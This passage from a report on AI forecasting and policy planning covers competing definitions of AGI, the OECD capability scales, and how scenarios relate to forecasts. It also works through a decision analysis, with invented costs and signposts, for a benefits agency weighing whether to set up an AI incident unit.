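The players also disagreed about values, which a common definition would not have settled. Those who worried more about China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed up American progress, while those more worried about safety would have given up some of the US lead to reach an understanding with China.

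Officials can make some decisions without using the term "AGI". *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten later exercises with 119 participants, in which someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus and causes a pandemic. AI might help to design such a virus before it meets any definition of AGI, so officials can prepare for that danger without agreeing on a definition.

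### One system, several verdicts

Whether an AI system counts as AGI can depend on the definition. One example would be a system that does nine in ten desk jobs as well as a typical employee but can't do physical work, forgets what it learned last week, and has only just gone on sale.

| Definition | Is it AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does most economically valuable work at human level | Unclear | Physical work may or may not count |
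| Matches the best professionals at virtually all mental tasks | No | It only matches typical employees |
| Matches a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities | No | It lacks long-term memory |
| Changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did | Not yet | Few people use it |
| Earns $100 billion in profits | Not yet | Its developer has only just started to sell it |

METR gives the profit test as an example of a definition based on economic effects. The first four come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The third produces a score, which was 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5.

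In *Levels of AGI* (2024), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed rating how well a system performs separately from how general it is, instead of asking whether or not it is AGI.

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | At least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
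| Virtuoso | At least as good as the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A narrow system can rank higher on this scale than a general one. Morris and colleagues rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow, and the ChatGPT of 2023 as general but only emerging. They use a separate scale, which runs from tool to agent, to describe how independently people let a system act.

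The levels make it easier to see when two forecasts are about different things. For instance, the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires at least Expert level, so its panel's median date of 2050 doesn't contradict a forecast of Competent AGI by 2035.

But people can disagree about whether a system has reached a level. A Competent AGI has to perform at least as well as the median skilled adult on most mental tasks. A system that meets that standard on 13 of 20 tasks passes if "most" means more than half, but fails if it means 80%. People also have to agree on which tasks to test.

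Another option is to replace a disputed term with the abilities that matter for the decision. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a January meeting where participants broadly agreed about the risks of advanced AI but disagreed about what AGI meant. They thought definitions based on benchmarks were poorly suited to judging strategic risk, and preferred to ask whether a system could automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods or change military outcomes.

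### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD spent five years developing a common measure with more than 50 experts and published a trial version in 2025. Its AI Capability Indicators compare AI with people on nine scales: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, handling objects, and robotic intelligence. Level 1 covers problems AI has already solved, and level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability. AI's rating on each scale is the highest level at which it performs reliably.

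All the OECD's ratings in the trial version fall between levels 2 and 3, with AI at level 3 for language and level 2 for social interaction. A software company and a trade union might disagree about whether AI will replace caseworkers, but both could use such ratings to discuss which parts of the job AI can't yet do. A later OECD paper compares the ratings with what each occupation requires. In a simplified version of that comparison, if a caseworker needs level 3 in language and level 4 in social interaction, AI meets the language requirement but falls two levels short in social interaction.

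The scales have several weaknesses.

- The OECD finalised the ratings in November 2024, so they are a poor guide to what AI can do now. It planned a first update for early 2026.
- Many abilities, such as creativity, have no good tests, so experts filled the gaps with their own judgement. The OECD criticises Google DeepMind's definition of superhuman AGI as hard to measure, but its own top levels have a similar problem.
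- Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, so a 3 on one scale may not mean the same as a 3 on another.

The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. But the ratings describe the best AI of any kind, including robots and narrow programs. Nine specialised systems, each at level 5 on a different scale, could therefore meet the benchmark even though none of them would be generally intelligent. A better benchmark would require a single system to reach level 5 on every scale.

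METR's time horizon has probably come closer to a common measure, since both the AI Futures Project and its critics use it. They disagree, however, about what a long horizon would mean for real work.

### Three disputed questions

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* traces most of the differences between experts' forecasts of AGI to three questions.

| Question | One view | The opposing view | What would help to settle it |
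|---|---|---|---|
| Are present methods enough to reach AGI? | Larger models with gradual improvements will keep learning general skills | Benchmark scores will rise, but models will stay unreliable on unfamiliar problems until someone finds new methods | How well models that cost $10 billion or more to train handle new kinds of task |
| How fast will AI spread? | Very capable AI will help organisations adopt it, and competition will hurry them | Regulation, liability, reorganisation and construction will take years, whatever AI can do | Perhaps nothing until much more capable AI exists |
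| How fast will AI improve once it aids research? | Years of progress could fit into months or weeks, possibly inside one company | Progress will speed up gradually and visibly, or shortages of hardware, data or ideas will limit it | How much AI research AI does, and whether progress accelerates as a result |

On the first question, both camps expect benchmark scores to rise, so another record score should not change anyone's mind. Performance on tasks unlike those in the training data would be better evidence, provided the camps agree beforehand on which tasks qualify. Suppose an AI system and a mathematician together proved a famous conjecture. Someone who thinks present methods are enough could cite the proof as a success on a truly new problem, while an opponent could credit the mathematician with the new ideas.

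The second question is harder because the same data can fit both views. The RAND report cites a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. It also cites Danish research that found AI had hardly affected the labour market up to early 2024. People who expect slow adoption see these findings as support. Their opponents reply that electricity also took decades to raise productivity, so a lack of early effects doesn't show that a technology will be unimportant.

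AI companies hold most of the evidence on the third question, such as records of who or what wrote their code. METR investigated Anthropic to try to get this evidence. Even a large rise in the share of research done by AI would not answer the question, because companies may need the extra help just to maintain the current pace.

A map like this is useful only if each camp recognises its own position in it. RAND thanks Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects very fast change, and Arvind Narayanan, who expects slow adoption, for feedback on the report. That is reassuring, though it doesn't mean that either of them approved the result.

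The map also leaves out values, which divided the players in Two Moonshots. Two officials could give the same answers to all three questions and still disagree about whether to race China. Anyone using the map for policy should add a question about which outcomes matter most.

### Whether scenario work brings people's thinking together

Planners often claim that scenarios change people's mental models, meaning their working ideas of how things fit together. In 2012 Margaret Glick and colleagues tested this with a questionnaire that people completed before and after scenario projects. It divided mental models into five styles: political, financial, efficiency, social and systems. After the projects, participants were more likely to show the efficiency, social and systems styles.

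Two related studies also compared answers from before and after scenario planning. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Perceptions of Learning Organization Characteristics* (Haeffner, Leone and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 133 people at ten US companies about how well their organisations learned, and found that their opinions improved on six of seven measures. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (Bodin, Chermack and Coons, 2016) found that 170 participants shifted towards relying on intuition when they made decisions, but it had no control group, so something else may have caused the shift. Thomas Chermack co-wrote all three studies, so they aren't independent.

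None of these results shows that people's thinking became more alike. Suppose two colleagues rate the importance of public trust at 2 and 4 out of 7 before a workshop, and at 3 and 7 after it. Their average rating rises from 3 to 5, but the gap between their ratings doubles from 2 to 4.

Researchers who study teams have a more direct method. In 2000 John Mathieu and colleagues asked pairs of students flying simulated combat missions to rate how closely parts of the task were related. Pairs with more similar ratings later worked together better and performed better. Organizers of an AI workshop could adapt this method by listing ten factors, such as AI's error rate and the number of appeals, and asking each participant privately which of the 45 pairs of factors are linked. If two participants agree on 27 pairs before the workshop and 36 after it, their agreement has risen from 60% to 80%.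 A comparison group would show whether the scenarios caused the increase.

### When a shared language misleads

People can use the same term without noticing that they mean different things by it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "slow takeoff" to mean that AI takes decades or centuries to get from human level to superintelligence, while the AI researcher Paul Christiano uses it to mean that the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. Two officials who both expect a slow takeoff could therefore be preparing for very different futures.

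When officials mean different things by a term such as AGI, defining it carefully is better than avoiding it, because they can compare definitions only after noticing that they use the same word. A group may have this problem if it agrees on a summary within minutes and then proposes incompatible plans. The organiser can check by describing three invented AI systems and asking everyone to write down, separately, which of them count as AGI.

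A dominant vocabulary can also narrow the range of futures that people consider. Avin borrows the biologist Drew Endy's phrase "the half pipe of doom" for discussions in which utopias and dystopias get all the attention. The term AGI can similarly draw attention to the day when one company's system passes a threshold, and away from the combined effects of many less capable systems. The OECD's scales, which start from human abilities, don't yet cover abilities that people lack. The RAND report mostly assumes that investment and progress will continue, and doesn't develop a scenario in which AI stagnates.

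People without a shared vocabulary would struggle to combine their ideas, but any vocabulary leaves some things out. A workshop can reduce this problem by introducing its terms only after participants have described some futures in their own words. If the futures the group then writes differ only in when AGI arrives, the vocabulary has probably become too narrow.

People can also agree and be wrong. Suppose three colleagues put the chance of an event at 20%, 50% and 80%, and after a day's discussion they all say 80%. If the event happens, their average Brier score (lower is better) improves from 0.31 to 0.04. If it doesn't, the score worsens from 0.31 to 0.64.

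A common language helps people find mistakes, even though it doesn't prevent them. titotal could show what was wrong with the *AI 2027* curve because both sides were discussing the same equation. But this works only if someone is willing to disagree, so the RAND report values structured disagreement above consensus. A group should be suspicious if its estimates have moved towards those of its most senior member and nobody can name a fact or argument that changed their mind.

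## Choosing tools for a question and acting on the results

Once people agree on what a question about AI means, they still have to pick a tool to answer it and decide what to do with the answer. Most futures tools are useful for some questions and misleading for others, so people should start with the question and choose a tool that suits it.

### Matching tools to questions

The table sorts questions into five kinds. For each kind, it gives a tool to use first, a second tool to check the result, and something that neither tool can provide.

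| Kind of question | Example | Use first | Check with | Don't ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near and measurable | What will the top score on a named benchmark be in six months? | Trend extrapolation | A forecasting tournament, or an AI forecaster tested on similar questions | What the score will mean for jobs |
| Distant but measurable | What share of benefit claims will AI decide in 2040? | A model with published inputs, or a trend fitted to several windows | The history of similar technologies, and the spread of answers in an expert survey | A single figure or year |
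| Undefined | How will AI change government? | A varied set of scenarios | Forecast questions drawn from each scenario | The probability of a whole scenario |
| Dependent on other people's choices | How will the staff union respond to automation? | Role-play | Records of similar disputes | The date of a technical breakthrough |
| About what we want | Which decisions should stay with people? | A workshop that includes the people affected | Scenarios in which the favoured answer turns out badly | A forecast |

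Trend extrapolation comes first for near-term questions because individual participants in the 2022 tournament didn't beat simple rules. Statistical methods also seemed more promising than judgement to the experts in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), a small Delphi study on how researchers should forecast AI. They still wanted a wide mix of methods, with judgement as a useful supplement. Role-play is the least secure choice in the table because the evidence for it comes from pay disputes and similar conflicts, not from AI.

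A second tool is a good check on the first only if it could be wrong for different reasons. For example, a survey of researchers who have all seen METR's chart is a poor check on METR's trend.

When two tools disagree, averaging their answers can hide the reason. Suppose a trend in AI's abilities implies that AI will decide 70% of claims in 2035, while the history of office computing suggests 20%. Neither tool supports the average of 45%. They may disagree because the trend describes what AI could do, while the history describes what agencies actually adopt. An official should therefore ask which of the two the plan depends on.

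A question can also move from one row to another. For example, once someone chooses a definition of AGI and a test for it, the question of when it will arrive becomes distant but measurable.

### Published guides

Hugh Courtney, Jane Kirkland and Patrick Viguerie of the consultancy McKinsey published a guide for business, *Strategy Under Uncertainty*, in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1997. It sorts decisions by how much uncertainty remains after the best possible analysis:

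1. One future is clear enough to plan for, and an ordinary forecast will do.
2. A few distinct futures are possible, such as a law passing or failing. Planners can analyse each one and estimate its probability.
3. The outcome could fall anywhere within a range. Planners should write a handful of scenarios that cover it.
4. Nobody can say what the range is. Planners can study similar cases from the past and ask what they would have to believe for a plan to make sense.

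These levels measure how much is unknown, while the table above also separates questions by what makes them hard. An official may know equally little about a union's response and about next year's AI models, but role-play helps predict only the union's response. The four levels don't cover questions about what people want. Questions about AGI's effects on society have long remained at the fourth level, which Courtney and his co-authors thought was rare and usually temporary.

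Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards*, reviewed 67 claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard and compared the methods used to make such claims. They rated each method on its rigour, how well it handles uncertainty, whether researchers with few resources can use it, and how useful it is for communication and policy. They found that no method was best for every purpose, but they were more concerned that people often relied on poorly executed versions of a method when better ones existed.

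Their question about resources is a useful addition to the table because a small agency may not be able to afford a three-round Delphi study. Seth Baum argued in a reply that more rigorous methods tend to be less accessible. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted this but thought researchers could easily improve both rigor and accessibility.

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* rates the signals that people use to judge when AGI will arrive.

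| Signal | Rating | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computation | High | More computation doesn't guarantee more ability |
| Investment | High | Investors can be wrong together |
| Forecasts of AGI moving earlier | High | Definitions vary, and the people asked are not a neutral sample |
| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | They may break if training methods or tests change |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | No track record; very sensitive to the inputs |
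| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Disciplines disagree, and the speed of adoption is unclear |

RAND rated how consistent and independent each signal was, not how accurately it predicts AGI's date, so a highly rated signal may still predict poorly. The high rating for forecasts moving earlier also seems too high. RAND treats surveys, markets and models as independent methods, but the people behind them see the same test results, and RAND itself warns that forecasters' shared social networks can lead to shared errors.

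RAND also argues that it makes little practical difference whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030. That may be true for a national strategy, but not for an agency that needs two years to hire and train a team.

### Attaching forecasts to scenarios

A scenario for 2040 is too broad to score for accuracy, and a forecast for next year may not cover enough to plan with, so Scoblic and Tetlock propose linking the two. Planners write several scenarios, work out what early signs of each would be visible within a few years, and turn those signs into questions for forecasters.

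Each question has to pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant.

Their example uses RAND's four scenarios for China in 2050, ranging from "Triumphant China" to "Imploding China". For the triumphant one, they suggest asking whether China would control a particular disputed island at the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its state television network would overtake Voice of America's weekly audience in Africa. If the forecasts for all these questions rise together, planners get a warning before any of the events happens.

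Choosing good questions is hard. A year of growth above 10% would have been strong evidence for the Triumphant China scenario, but slower growth is little evidence against it, because China could still dominate the world by 2050 without such a year. The questions also need to cover different subjects, so that one surprise doesn't affect all the answers. Scoblic and Tetlock argue for their method but don't report a trial of it.

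RAND and Metaculus have since turned the idea into a procedure, which Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman describe in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. A team breaks each scenario into the forces behind it and the signals that would reveal those forces, then writes forecast questions about the signals. The team prioritises questions by the value of the information, which depends on whether an answer could change a decision. As forecasts change, it updates the scenarios and briefs officials in time for the next round of planning.

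The two approaches to planning differ on how much probabilities matter. RAND's AGI report recommends preparing for AGI because it is plausible and serious, without debating precise odds, as defence planners do for a war over Taiwan. Scoblic and Tetlock, writing about national security in general, point out that a government that prepared for every imaginable threat could do little else. An agency with a fixed budget therefore needs at least rough odds, and how rough they can be depends on the decision.

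### Starting from the plan

Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe a method called robust decision making, which looks for plans that do tolerably well across many futures. Planners usually predict the future first and then choose the best plan for it. Robust decision making starts with a plan and searches for the futures in which it fails:

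1. The people responsible agree on their goals, the actions they could take and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, each time with different assumptions.
3. They look for the conditions that separate the runs in which the plan works from those in which it fails.
4. Officials change the plan or compare it with others, and repeat the process until they settle on one that is good enough across a wide range of futures.

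A water agency in southern California used this method to test a 25-year plan. The plan failed in about 120 of 200 cases, meaning it cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. Most failures occurred when three conditions coincided: at least 10% less rain and snow, less of it soaking into the ground, and unexpectedly large effects of climate change on imported water. If the agency kept the same plan but reviewed it every five years and corrected any growing shortfall, failures fell to about 30. The agency chose a version with extra recycling and storage, which failed in 25 cases.

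These counts depend on which assumptions the analysts chose to include, so failure in 30 of 200 cases doesn't mean a 15% chance of failure.

The method can also expose an assumption that determines the answer. In 2007, the US Congress debated whether to renew the government's backing for terrorism insurance. Two government bodies estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that renewal would save taxpayers money at almost any other level of compensation.

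RAND developed the method and chose both of these success stories. The method also needs a model that people trust. Engineers understand how rain refills an aquifer, but nobody has an equally good model of how AI will affect a benefits agency. The agency can still use the main idea and work through a few cases by hand.

### An agency's decision

Suppose a benefits agency is considering an AI incident unit, a team that would investigate fraud and wrong decisions involving AI and could switch off a faulty system. The agency could build the whole unit now, wait, or prepare in stages by training a few investigators now and completing the unit if AI advances quickly.

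The agency counts progress as fast if, by the end of 2029, AI decides more than half of new claims at three similar agencies abroad. It expects that its own claimants and contractors will by then be using equally capable systems, and that serious incidents will follow. The costs in this example are invented. They are in millions of dollars and include the harm that the agency fails to prevent.

| Plan | Cost if progress is slow | Cost if progress is fast | Expected cost at a 20% chance of fast progress |
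|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 0 | 60 | 12 |
| Prepare in stages | 2 | 25 | 6.6 |

If p is the chance of fast progress, the expected costs are:

- build now: 10
- wait: 60p
- prepare in stages: 2 + 23p

Waiting and preparing in stages cost the same when 60p = 2 + 23p, which gives p = 2/37, or about 5%. Preparing in stages and building now cost the same when 2 + 23p = 10, which gives p = 8/23, or about 35%. Waiting is therefore cheapest when p is below about 5%, preparing in stages when p is between about 5% and 35%, and building now when p is above about 35%.

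The forecast only has to place the chance in one of these three bands. Forecasts of 10%, 20% and 30% differ by up to a factor of three, but all of them support preparing in stages. A verbal forecast may be too vague for this. Harvard Kennedy School (2026) reports Philip Tetlock's warning that experts use phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%. That range overlaps the bands for preparing in stages and for building.

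When two forecasts favor different options, choosing the wrong one may add little cost. If one forecaster says 20%, which favors preparing in stages, and another says 50%, which favors building now, the agency could reasonably consider either option. Preparing in stages would cost 3.5 more than building if 50% is right, and building would cost 3.4 more than preparing in stages if 20% is right. Waiting would cost 20 more than building if 50% is right, so the agency should rule out waiting before debating the other two options.

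The table also shows the most that a better forecast could be worth. If the chance of fast progress is 20%, an agency that knew the future would pay nothing in the 80% of cases where progress is slow and 10 in the rest, for an average of 2. Preparing in stages costs 6.6 on average, so even a perfect forecast would save the agency only 4.6, and an imperfect one would save less.

### When nobody can agree on the odds

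If officials can't even agree on a band, they can compare plans by regret, which is how much more a plan costs than the best plan for the future that happens. If progress is slow, the best plan is to wait, at a cost of 0, and if it is fast, the best plan is to build now, at a cost of 10.

| Plan | Regret if progress is slow | Regret if progress is fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | 0 | 10 |
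| Wait | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Prepare in stages | 2 | 15 | 15 |

Building now has the smallest worst-case regret, so an agency that wants to limit that regret should build. But this rule ignores probability, so it would still favour building if the chance of fast progress were 1%, when waiting has an expected cost of only 0.6. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a similar problem with the argument that too little preparation for AGI is worse than too much. Taken to extremes, that argument can justify almost any level of spending, while the harms of excessive caution, such as research that nobody pursues, are hard to see.

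The result also depends on the invented costs. If preparing in stages cost 19 instead of 25 in a fast future, its largest regret would be 9, and it would rank ahead of building.

An analyst using robust decision making would instead look for what could make the staged plan fail. The cost of 25 holds only if the agency notices fast progress in time and can hire enough people to complete the unit. Otherwise, the agency might pay the full 60 on top of the 2 it has already spent.

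The plan's success depends on whether progress is fast or slow, whether the warning comes early or late, and whether suitable investigators are available to hire. The plan fails in three of the eight combinations. In all three, progress is fast and either the warning comes late, nobody suitable is available, or both. An agreement to borrow trained investigators from another agency would prevent the failure caused by hiring alone. Preventing the other two would require an earlier warning.

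Suppose hiring is no problem, but there is a one in five chance that the warning comes too late. The average cost of the staged plan in a fast future rises from 25 to 32.4, and the range of probabilities of a fast future for which it is the cheapest plan shrinks from 5–35% to about 7–26%. If the warning came too late more than about two times in three, the staged plan would never be the cheapest.

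*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly recommends that policymakers have the resources to act early and scale up, and that regulation respond quickly as conditions change. For the agency, this means the plan's value depends partly on good warnings.

### Choosing signposts

A signpost is an observable event that planners choose in advance as the trigger for revising a plan. A good signpost is much more likely to occur in one future than in another.

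Suppose the agency starts with a 20% chance of fast progress. It thinks a certain test result has a 60% chance of appearing by the end of 2027 if progress is going to be fast, but only a 10% chance if progress is going to be slow. Out of 100 possible futures, 20 are fast, and the result appears in 12 of them. The other 80 are slow, and it appears in 8. If the agency sees the result, the chance of fast progress rises to 12 in 20, or 60%, which is well into the band for building. If the result doesn't appear, the chance falls to 10%, and the agency continues in stages.

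A new record on a popular benchmark would be a poor signpost. If it had a 90% chance of appearing if progress were fast and an 80% chance if progress were slow, seeing it would raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance of fast progress only from 20% to 22%.

The agency could use the following invented signposts:

| Signpost | What it would suggest | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|
| An independent test finds that AI on general sale handles 80% of complete claims as accurately as caseworkers | Other agencies could soon automate most claims | Completes the unit |
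| A similar agency abroad lets AI decide a quarter of new claims | Adoption has begun | Asks that agency for its incident records and trains more investigators |
| Auditors link 20 fraud cases in three months to AI | Harm is arriving, whatever the tests show | Sends the trained investigators to work on fraud at once |
| None of these happens by the end of 2028 | Fast progress by the end of 2029 is unlikely | Stops expanding and reviews the plan |

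The last row matters because planners often choose signs for doing more but forget to choose any for stopping. The agency should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Two independent signposts, each as informative as the test result in the example, would raise the estimated chance of fast progress to 90%. A second signpost would add very little if it were just another test of the same product.

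A signpost must also appear early enough. If completing the unit takes nine months, a signpost that comes three months before the first serious incident is too late. RAND's AGI report recommends matching the evidence to the type of policy. Safety measures should begin when someone demonstrates a dangerous ability, before it is in wide use. Help for displaced workers can wait for changes in jobs and wages, but governments have to prepare the programmes for it years in advance. The incident unit is a safety measure, so the independent test is a better trigger than the agency's own fraud figures.

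RAND recommends clear triggers for reassessing a plan but warns against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests meant to last for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, and people dispute their importance when AI reaches them. One of RAND's own triggers, AI that can complete multiweek software projects on its own, has this problem because people would disagree about whether to count projects that are easy to check.

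The same history can also support an argument for automatic responses, since officials who are free to reconsider may keep finding reasons to do nothing. As a compromise, the agency could require a meeting within two weeks of a signpost being reached. The planned action would then go ahead unless the director gave written reasons against it. This would keep a person responsible, which Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, insisted on when she spoke alongside Tetlock.

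Someone also has to keep the signposts up to date. RAND's table of indicators lists leading models as still well below expert level on tests such as ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, but an earlier chapter of the same report gives one model a score of about 85% on that test. For AI, a review every three months would be safer than one every five years, the water agency's interval.

### Questions to ask about a forecast or scenario

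Most people receive forecasts and scenarios that someone else has made. For a forecast, they can ask:

1. What exactly has to happen, by when, and who decides whether it has?
2. How well has this forecaster or method done on similar questions, compared with a simple rule?
3. Which assumption affects the answer most, and what would the answer be if a reasonable critic chose it?
4. Who paid for the forecast and the data behind it? OpenAI, for instance, funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. According to RAND, the mathematicians who contributed to it learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a new model's score.
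5. What answer would change my decision?

For a scenario, the useful questions are different:

1. Which futures did the writers leave out, and would my plan work in them?
2. Whose choices did the writers make for them, and would those people really choose that?
3. What should be visible within a year if this is starting to happen, and would it also be visible in the other scenarios?
4. Could the same ending come about in another way?
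5. What would I do differently after reading it?

If nothing in a forecast or scenario could change the decision, the reader can stop there.

Suppose the director of the benefits agency reads that there is a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2029. The forecast is about an AI system in a laboratory, while the agency's plan depends on AI deciding claims at three agencies abroad, so the director can't compare the 50% directly with the 35% above which the agency should build the unit now. Governments need time to buy and test such systems, so the director's staff might estimate a 40% chance that the three agencies will be using AI this way by the same date if AGI arrives, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The chance that matters to the agency is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 25%, and the cheapest plan is still to prepare in stages.
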